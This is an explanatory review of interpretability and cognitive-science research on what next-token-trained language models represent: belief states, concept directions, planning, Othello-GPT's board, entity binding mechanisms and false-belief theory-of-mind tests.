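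These machines had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The belief states of real language would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what it would keep. Shai and colleagues suggest that such a model must infer both what kind of user is writing and that user's current state. Their experiments read the activations but did not change them to test whether the model uses the belief states. A transformer built by hand predicts the second machine perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear form, even though training tends to produce it.

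### Concepts and directions

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, aim their theorem at language models themselves. They assume that hidden concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts. On this assumption, the context gives no further information about the next token once the concepts are fixed. The concepts must therefore include everything that links the two, such as grammar and topic as well as mood.

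If a model predicts perfectly and certain conditions hold, its final representation of the context is approximately

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b.

The brackets contain the log probability of each combination of concepts given the context, A is a fixed matrix that mixes them, and b is a constant vector. For the shop's customer, the two entries are ln(8/9) and ln(1/9), and their difference is the running score of 2.08. The theorem would explain why linear probes and steering often work, because changing the evidence about one concept moves the representation in a consistent direction.

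The approximation depends on three conditions. The model's output vectors for different tokens must be varied enough, which they almost always are. Swapping one next token for another must not change the probabilities of the concepts too much. The context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues write ε for the total probability of every combination of concepts except the most likely one, and ε must be close to zero for the approximation to hold. In the shop example, ε is about 0.01 if "refund" follows "still waiting" and about 0.15 if something else does.

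Bender and Koller could object to this last condition, because it assumes that a text leaves little doubt about what lies behind it. A reader who has the whole story about the keys can be almost certain that Tom's "oh, lovely" is a complaint, but someone reading a curt email may have little idea of the writer's mood. Liu and colleagues roughly estimated ε from the outputs of 27 probes and found that it was about 0.75 or higher in 95% of cases. They treat this only as a stand-in for the real quantity and still calculate a small error, but the estimate does not support the idea that ε is near zero in real text.

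They also tested a consequence of the theorem on open models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. They used 27 kinds of word pair, such as male and female forms, countries and capitals, and verbs and their past tenses. For each kind, they compared the average difference between the two words' representations with the weights of a linear probe trained to tell them apart. The difference and the weights pointed in similar directions for the same concept and mostly did not for different concepts, even when computed from separate halves of the data. Eight further sets, including good against bad and authentic against fake, gave a similar pattern. This is decent evidence that models represent many concepts as directions. But all of these concepts are visible in single words, and none of them is about what a writer is trying to achieve.

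*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts from a table of which words ever follow which contexts, without assuming hidden concepts. In an idealised model trained for long enough, the vectors for words and contexts are arranged according to the main patterns in this table, which singular value decomposition, a standard method, extracts and ranks by strength. For a set of sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Stronger patterns emerge earlier in training. A small transformer distinguished animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, and learned finer distinctions, such as whether an organism lives in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

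On real text, single patterns rarely meant anything to a human reader, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, months or proper names. The theory ignores the architecture by letting every vector take any value. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, but real models have far fewer. The proof about the order of learning uses a simpler loss than the one language models train on. If the theory roughly holds for real models, a model would represent a mood only if the mood changed which words follow many different contexts, and it would probably learn to do so later than it learned the broad grammatical categories.

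### How later tokens shape earlier features

Suppose a story says that someone moved Tom's keys while Tom was out. The token after "out" is a full stop. Tom's ignorance of the move doesn't help to predict the full stop, but it matters in the next sentence, when he goes looking for his keys. Why would training on next-token prediction lead a model to infer Tom's ignorance by the time it reads "out"?

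Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, find the answer in the gradient, the calculation of how each weight should change to lower the loss. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at all its positions, and a model's activations at one position can affect its predictions at many later ones. For any position and layer, the gradient splits exactly into three parts:

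∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared).

The direct part comes from predicting the token right after "out" from the vector at "out". The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, because attention heads at later positions read that vector. The shared part comes from computations that don't pass through the vector. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it is useful elsewhere will also appear at "out".

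Rofin and colleagues checked this on an artificial task. The first half of each text consisted of random tokens, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the first. In the first half, knowing that the previous token was an "A" doesn't help a model predict the next one, which is random. Ordinary models represented this information anyway. The researchers then blocked the pre-cached part with myopic training (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*), which stops the loss at later positions from adjusting what a model computes at earlier ones. Models trained this way couldn't learn the task. The representation was most fragile when the researchers also removed sharing by giving the two halves separate weights.

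On simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss of tiny models from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected how well probes could read parts of speech and other grammatical properties. Information about how far into a story a token stood came partly from pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues infer that models can learn simple grammar from immediate predictions alone, while later predictions help them learn more complex properties of a story. Position in a story is a fairly weak example of a complex property, and they did not probe for characters' goals or feelings.

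Wu and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a larger model. They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 normally and myopically, and the losses were 3.28 and 3.40. A version with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context. The likely reason, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features that help predict the next token are often the same ones that help later. Pre-caching became more important with size among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Size alone can't explain why the two studies differ, though, since Rofin's models were tiny and had the larger gap. The studies also used different kinds of text.

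Transformers can pre-cache when a task demands it. Wu and colleagues had a model add up a complicated function of the ten previous numbers, which is much easier if the model has already computed the function at each earlier position. In one setting, the error was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Tom's ignorance about the keys is a better candidate for pre-caching than a customer's frustration, which is more like a breadcrumb because it affects the next word as well as many later ones.

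### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a model representing something not stated in its training data. Li and colleagues trained it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them over. Each of the model's 60 tokens stands for a square on which a player can move, and a game is a list of these tokens. Li and colleagues didn't give the model the rules or tell it that there is a board. They chose Othello partly because it has far too many possible games to memorise.

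The model learned to predict legal Othello moves, and Li and colleagues could recover the board from its activations using small neural networks as probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later used linear probes to identify the current player's discs, as reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues paused its computation in the middle of a game and adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then let the computation finish and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions largely matched those moves, even when no legal game could reach the altered position. Memorised sequences can't explain this result, because the training data couldn't have included a game leading to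 such a position.

Shai and colleagues offer an explanation for why Othello-GPT represents the board. In a game like Othello, the position determines which moves can follow for the rest of the game, so the position is the belief state. If so, a perfect predictor should represent every square. Later tests found that Othello-GPT represents the board less completely than this, particularly when different positions allow the same next moves.

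Rofin and colleagues use the three parts of the gradient to explain the patches. At any moment, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. The researchers retrained the model and added up how much each part of the gradient contributed to the representation of each kind of square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these contributions.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
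|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For a square that doesn't affect the next move, the direct part contributed nothing detectable. The model still learned to represent such squares, mostly through sharing, because they matter at other points and in other games. But it represented them less well than relevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. If language models work the same way, they will represent Tom's belief most clearly where the next few words depend on it, and probing elsewhere may give a weak result.

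### Planning ahead

A model plans, in the usual sense, if it represents something it will write later and that representation affects what it writes first. Carrying information that later turns out to be useful is not enough to count as planning.

In the clearest example, published by Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted a representation of "green", it ended the line with "green". These interventions changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, so the model was evidently writing towards a chosen ending. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further as an assistant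 after pretraining, so the experiment can't establish how much of this skill came from pretraining.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, did include base models. They recorded four base models and their post-trained versions at the end of a prompt, before any of the answer existed, and trained probes to predict properties of the answer. These included its length, the number of steps in a solution, which of four animals a story would feature, and which option the model would choose after some reasoning. The probes did better than chance on both kinds of model and kept much of their accuracy on prompts from other datasets. Base models did worse on length and number of steps. (Sofroniew and colleagues report that a model can prepare the emotional tone of a reply in a similar way.)

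It is less clear that all of this is planning. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe could predict length from the request alone. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may be detecting how hard the question is. Dong and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. They also found that the probes became less accurate in the middle of an answer and recovered towards the end, which they interpret as a rough outline followed by more local writing. This pattern would fit equally well if the prompt made some answers more likely than others and the model selected one later.

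Results from Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion weights, support this caution. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features and measured how much the predictions changed at the next token and at later ones. The features that mainly affected predictions of later tokens were, surprisingly, less useful than others for forecasting the next five tokens from the current activations. So later words may be predictable mostly because neighbouring words depend on similar features, without the model having computed anything for them in advance.

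How far ahead a model's computations reach seems to depend on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computations contain about each later token before it starts to answer. In models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, the computations contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In models that had learned to find paths, they remained fairly informative about much later tokens, even when training used only next-token prediction.

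### When the right answer is hard to learn

Path-finding is also where next-token training has failed most strikingly. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask whether training will find a good next-token predictor in the first place. Two familiar arguments about the objective don't address this question. Defenders point out that the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a good enough next-token predictor can produce anything. Critics reply that small errors accumulate. With an error rate of 1% per token, a model has only about a 13% chance of getting through 200 tokens without a mistake.

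Their test uses a star-shaped map, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model gets the starting point at the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of all the links, and must write out the path from start to goal. An easy way to do this is to begin at the goal and trace the links back to the centre.

Next-token training doesn't teach the model the easy way, which is to trace the path backwards. During training, the model predicts each point on the path given all the correct earlier points. From the second step onwards, it can look up the current point in the list and copy whatever comes next. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Only the first step out from the centre requires knowing where the path ends. Once the model has learned the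 cheat, the token for that step is the only one that still trains it to trace the path backwards. That training signal is all-or-nothing, because one wrong step in the tracing makes the first move no better than a guess.

The models fitted all 200,000 training examples, but on new maps of the same shape with five paths, they chose the right path about a fifth of the time, which is no better than chance. This was true of small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. When given a random first step, most models followed that path to its end almost perfectly, whether or not it led to the goal. Having the models give the path in reverse order fixed the problem. Training a model to predict the whole path without seeing the earlier points also worked in some of the easier cases, so the architecture could evidently represent a solution.

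Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories. An author may decide on a backstory before inventing the conflict that the backstory will later resolve. In training, the backstory is already in the text when the model predicts the resolution, so the model may never learn that the author needed the backstory to plan the conflict. The same could happen with moods. Once a letter contains "I am furious", a model can use those words to predict much of what follows, so it has less need to detect the anger in the opening lines.

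This objection is weaker for ordinary text than for star-shaped maps. In the map task, the difficulty lies in predicting one token, whereas a writer's anger usually affects many tokens, including those that come before anyone mentions it. Writers also spell out intermediate steps, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept earlier results showing that models can learn otherwise unlearnable tasks when the training text includes such steps. The path-finding models in *Internal Planning in Language Models* are further evidence that next-token training doesn't always lead to short-sighted computation. But low training loss doesn't guarantee that a model represents what produced the text, since the models that failed on the star-shaped maps fit their training data very well and had still learned the wrong procedure.

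### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model may also predict new cases correctly without having learned what produces them. Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, but it was Newton who found the law of gravitation, which explains the orbits and applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

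A model with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. After a little further training to predict the force on each planet, it still predicted the forces poorly. A search for the formula that best described its force predictions produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a comparison model that had the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as inputs.

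The task may explain part of the failure. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a star, so their positions reveal very little about their mass, which the force depends on. The model therefore had little need to represent mass to predict positions. But this doesn't explain why none of the formulas contained the inverse square of the distance, which the model could have inferred from the positions.

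Vafa and colleagues used a more general test for Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled new ones. A model that organises games by their positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves, and should distinguish between different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer without Othello pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining therefore made no real difference to the first score and lowered the second.

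Models disproportionately confused positions that had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to write out the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Confusing such positions increases the loss only later in the game, when they lead to different moves. Shai's theory requires a perfect predictor to distinguish them, but these models were good predictors with some remaining error.

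Rofin and colleagues reply that the models do represent squares that don't affect the next move, less robustly than the others but better than chance. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also concludes that models trained on Othello learn the structure of the game and don't merely memorise patterns. Li's intervention showed that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves, the task it was trained for, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses such a representation when it learns something new. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The models that did better on Vafa's test also performed better after further training on new tasks, such as telling which player has more discs.

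Language models also have an advantage over the models in these experiments, because writers often name the states behind their words. Lists of positions or moves never mention the force or the board behind them, but customers who write "still waiting" sometimes add that they are frustrated, and novelists tell readers what a character wants or fears. In such passages "frustrated" is itself a token to predict, so connecting the word with the situations and phrases that go with it directly lowers the loss. A late parcel and a frustrated customer then sometimes lead to different predictions, since a customer may wait patiently for a late parcel or be furious about the contents of one that arrived on time.

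## How do models keep track of who and what in a text?

To answer "Ann has the tea and Bob has the coffee. What does Bob have?", a model has to represent who has which drink. Representing only which people and drinks the text mentions isn't enough, because "Ann has the coffee and Bob has the tea" mentions the same ones. Psychologists call this the binding problem. It also matters for emotions, since a model could represent Tom, Maria and annoyance and still get wrong who is annoyed with whom.

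The pairing exists only in this text, so the model's weights can't contain it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that binding has to happen in the activations.

### Following things that change

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early attempt to find such information. They looked for entity states, meaning whatever is currently true of a person or thing in a text. They studied BART and T5, which were pretrained to restore damaged text rather than to predict the next token. They trained both models further on text adventure games and on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, then used linear probes to read each object's current state from the models.

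For T5, the probe got everything right for 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% from assuming that nothing had changed since the start. In the games, the figures were 96.9% and 74.1%. Pretraining contributed more than the further training. Without pretraining, the best model scored 62.8% on the beakers, about the same as assuming that nothing had changed. The researchers also took a run in which someone had emptied one beaker and replaced the representation of a second beaker with one from a run in which the second beaker was empty. T5 then wrote instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9%.

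Kim and Schuster objected in 2023 that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases. Their own test describes the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 operations such as moving a glass from Box 6 to Box 4, and asks what is in each box. Models trained only on text failed it, even with 175 billion weights, and the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had specialised training on code. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal ran the test on open models. The smallest that did well had 13 billion weights and 500 billion extra tokens of code, or 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of code. (Programs constantly change the values of named variables, so it's plausible that code would be good practice.)

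But moving things between numbered boxes is rather like running a program. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, used short stories instead. In one, Dora moves a watch from a bag to a basket and then a wallet from the same bag to a box. A model passes if it gives a higher probability to Dora later picking up the watch from the basket than from the bag. Guessing gives 50%. The Pythia base models' accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion. The version with 410 million weights did about as well as people, who averaged 79.3%. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words, such as "kel" for "key", changed models' accuracy by at most three percentage points.

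Drożdż and Heilbron also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of another model family, OLMo 2. Instruction tuning made the models much better at giving written answers to questions about the stories, but no better at assigning the higher probability to the right ending, so the tracking evidently came from pretraining.

Calling these results "human-level" is generous, because people had at most 40 seconds to read a story, while a transformer can look back at any word in it. In some of the published examples, the wrong ending also mentions a place that isn't in the story, so a model could reject it without tracking anything. Pythia's training text includes code, so we can't tell from these results whether tracking would develop without code.

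### Marking who came first

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model keeps track of which things belong together by tagging them. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model adds one vector as a tag to the activations for Alice and France, and a different vector to those for Bob and Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, it finds the country with the same tag as Bob and names its capital.

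Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B, a base model. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. When they also swapped the tags on the names, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97% or more. This is strong evidence, because if the first swap had merely damaged the model, a second would be unlikely to repair it. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect. They found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model.

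Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, concluded that tags differ mainly by order. An ordering ID marks whether an item came first, second or third among items of its kind. Ann is the first person and tea the first drink, while Bob and coffee are both second, so a model can match each person with a drink by their order.

Dai and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B and other base models lists of seven objects in boxes. One list put coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, they found a direction along which the boxes were arranged in the order they were listed. When they moved the activations for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. Further steps produced the map and then later objects, although a step sometimes skipped an object or left the answer unchanged.

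The direction doesn't simply encode how many tokens into the text a box appears. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the beginning shifted every token but kept the order the same, and barely changed a box's place along the direction. Feng and Steinhardt likewise found that answers hardly changed when they altered the positions of the names after the model had processed them.

Models use order to bind things, but they also record order when there is nothing to bind. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any particular box, the ordering IDs were still there.

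### Three ways to find the coffee

Counting works well for two drinks but less well for twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models combine counting with two other ways of retrieving an answer. Here is how each would work for Ann and Bob.

- **Positional:** The model works out that Bob belongs to the second pair, then retrieves the drink in the second pair, which is coffee.
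- **Lexical:** The model carries the name "Bob" forward and looks for the drink bound to it. This is possible because "coffee" comes after "Bob" in the text, so an attention head can already have copied information about Bob to the position of "coffee".
- **Reflexive:** The model carries a pointer to the answer itself, here "coffee", and follows it back to that word.

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout until one asks "Who has the coffee?" The answer, "Bob", now comes before the word that identifies it. Attention only reads backwards, so no information about the coffee can reach the position of "Bob". Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Bob" to the position of "coffee". The word "coffee" in the question picks up the pointer, and the final token uses it to find "Bob". (Other researchers call this pattern of leaving an address and returning to it a lookback, and have studied it in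 stories about belief.)

All three mechanisms give the right answer, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by asking ordinary questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used activation patching between pairs of texts for which the mechanisms predict different answers. Each text needs at least four pairs of items, such as a person and a drink. In an example in their format, the first text is "Ann has the tea, Bob has the coffee, Cleo has the juice and Dan has the milk. What does Dan have?" and the second is "Bob has the juice, Ann has the tea, Cleo has the coffee and Dan has the milk. What does Bob have?" The experimenter copies the activations at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first text, just before the model retrieves its answer.

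| Answer after patching | What the copied activations must have carried |
|---|---|
| Tea | "The first pair", which is Ann's in the original text (positional) |
| Coffee | "Bob", who has the coffee in the original text (lexical) |
| Juice | A pointer to "juice" (reflexive) |
| Milk | Nothing that changed the answer |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patch had carried over a pointer to "juice" or the finished answer to the second question. They changed the second text so that its answer was a word absent from the first, as if Bob had lemonade. If the patch carried a finished answer, the model would output "lemonade". It didn't at the layer they had chosen, but it did when they patched one layer later. So at the chosen layer the model had a pointer, and the first text had no lemonade for it to refer to.

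These experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and lists of up to 20 groups. At the beginning and end of a long list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were items close to the right position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which each pick out a single item, took over where the positional mechanism became unreliable. Models relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, as in "What does Bob have?", and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first, as in "Who has the coffee?"

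The positional mechanism became steadily worse in the middle of the list as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Padding the short lists with filler to match the longest one made little difference, so the number of items mattered more than the length of the text. With only Ann and Bob there is no middle, which is probably why position could explain all the results of earlier experiments with two or three pairs.

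Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives every item i in the list a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | P, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = L) + w_ref · 1(i = R).

P, L and R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ is greatest when P is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add a bonus to only one item, and the size of the bonus depends on that item's place. In the patched example, P = 1, L = 2 and R = 3. Tea gets the peak of the bell curve, coffee and juice each get a bonus plus some of the curve's tail, and milk gets only the tail. For the original question about Ann and Bob, all three mechanisms point to coffee, so their contributions add up.

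The researchers fitted the formula to the results of patching Gemma 2 2B and tested it on combinations of P, L and R that they had held back. On a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's probabilities for the items averaged 0.95 against the model's. A version with only a sharp positional mechanism averaged 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). A version with only a positional mechanism that could blur scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in a group the question asked for. The 0.95 measures how well the formula predicts the model when the mechanisms conflict, not how often the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

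In natural text, other sentences separate the facts. With up to 10,000 tokens of filler in total between the facts, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially in the first half of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs, which would also matter in long conversations.

All nine models were instruction-tuned, so these experiments can't show that next-token prediction alone produces the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Prediction probably contributes a lot, since Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that base models already have circuits for tracking entities and that fine-tuning strengthens them. So far, only tags and ordering IDs have direct support from experiments on base models.

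### Several facts about one person

Ann may have the tea but want the coffee, so a model also needs to keep different facts about the same person apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that two post-trained models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, do this with a kind of grid, with one coordinate for the person and the other for the relation. If a text gives Sean's birthplace and current home, and then Jose's, Jose's current home, Berlin, belongs in the cell for the second person and second relation.

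The researchers moved the activations for "Berlin" around the grid and asked the model a question whose answer was Berlin. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activations were in the right cell and fell smoothly as they moved away from it. Disturbing activations within the grid made the model much less accurate, while equally strong disturbances in random directions had little effect.

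The coordinate for relations also reflects meaning. In texts about people's jobs, "works as" and "serves as" were close to each other and further from "hates being" and "dislikes being". A model could therefore use the same grid to keep what Bob does separate from how he feels about it. But the texts were artificial, and the study didn't test for emotions as such.

### Who did what to whom

Language models seem to give these relationships less weight than human brains do. In *When word order matters* (*eLife*, 2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

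For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two vectors were. They then calculated the correlation between these similarities. The most informative pairs were the 918 that shared most of their words. In the brain's language network, the correlations for those pairs were:

| Method of representing the sentences | Correlation with brain activity |
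|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

The five transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) lists them as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings. Most are built to turn a sentence into a vector, and none is a current chat model. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) had also found that the sentence representations of four language models differed from people's judgements of similarity.

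Fodor and colleagues examined one larger model, Llama 3, layer by layer. Two early layers had a slight positive correlation with brain activity, but their representations largely reflected sentence length and visual similarity. From the fifth layer onwards, the correlations were moderately negative. So the mismatch isn't confined to small models, but one larger model isn't enough to establish whether it persists as models grow.

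Even the best method correlated only weakly with the scans. When other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, their ratings barely correlated with brain activity for the 918 pairs. Those people understood who brought what to whom, so a poor match with the scans is not evidence of poor understanding.

Fodor and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers lack information about roles. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, compared with 0.639 for the transformers' vectors. Their most brain-like method relied on GPT-4 to label who did what in each sentence.

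The work on binding suggests how a model can answer correctly even though its vectors for two such sentences are nearly the same. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the ordering IDs lie mainly along one direction, so swapping Ann's and Bob's drinks could leave the vectors almost the same overall and still change the answer to "What does Bob have?"

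## Do models trained on text pass tests of false belief?

If Maria moves the keys from the drawer to her coat without Tom knowing, a model can track where the keys are and still be wrong about where Tom thinks they are. Psychologists use stories like this, called false belief tests, to find out whether children can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. In the original version, from the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi goes out and his mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. Children pass if they point to the cupboard where Maxi left it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

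Tom's belief has to be false because, if he had watched Maria move the keys, anyone could answer correctly just by remembering where the keys are. But a test made up only of false beliefs can be passed without any notion of belief, by always naming the place where the keys used to be. A good test therefore includes matching true belief stories, in which Tom sees the move and that rule gives the wrong answer.

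### Kosinski's successes and Ullman's changes

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 false belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, roughly the level of three-and-a-half-year-olds, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, the level of six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that models might develop theory of mind as a by-product of training on language, because it would help them predict text about people with different beliefs.

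In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside the bag, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the bag contains chocolate.

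| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Kosinski's original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |

GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in a story where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. It gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had moved it. (The example is slightly unclear because the story adds that neither man knows what happened while he was away.) Trivial details of the prompt also mattered. Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed on the transparent bag when the text went on to what Sam loves eating, but this failure depended on an extra space between two sentences. Without the extra space, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn.

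Ullman thinks a few failures should count for more than many successes. He gives the example of a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Such a machine has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general procedure for working out beliefs. It is less convincing as evidence that the model represented nothing about beliefs, because a shortcut may have overridden a better mechanism on unusual stories.

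Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, built a larger test from the two sets of stories. They added true belief versions and up to four altered versions of each original, which gave 183 questions. The 15 models did worse on the altered stories, and the researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. On ToMi, an older set of stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 70% of questions correctly, or 73% when it reasoned step by step.

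Kosinski responded to the criticism by revising the tasks in a new version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task now consists of a false belief story, three true belief stories and reversed versions of all four. The model completes two sentences about each story, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and solves the task only if it gets all 16 right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and smaller and older models solved none.

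This scoring is strict. Guessing between the two possible words would solve about one task in 65,000. A model with a 90% chance of getting each completion right would solve only 19% of tasks, if its mistakes were independent. So GPT-3.5 may have got most of the individual sentences right. GPT-4 also handled changes much like those GPT-3.5 had failed on. When Sam looked inside the bag before reading the label, GPT-4 completed the story with Sam telling a friend about a bag of popcorn 88.5% of the time. It did so 99.6% of the time when a cousin had told Sam about the popcorn.

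Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered Ullman's transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that many errors on Ullman's stories disappear when the text spells out such implications. The original failures are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that models can't reason about beliefs, though this doesn't obviously explain why GPT-3.5 went wrong when Sam had filled the bag herself.

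By 2024, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false-belief tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a study with 1,907 human participants. The same overview warns that many of the older tests were probably in GPT-4's training data and that it may have memorised their wording. Kosinski's stories were new, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for those results, but GPT-4's training data certainly included descriptions of the classic test, and the model had also gone through post-training. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for controls like those in animal research, where experiments must rule out learned associations before researchers credit a chimpanzee with understanding beliefs.

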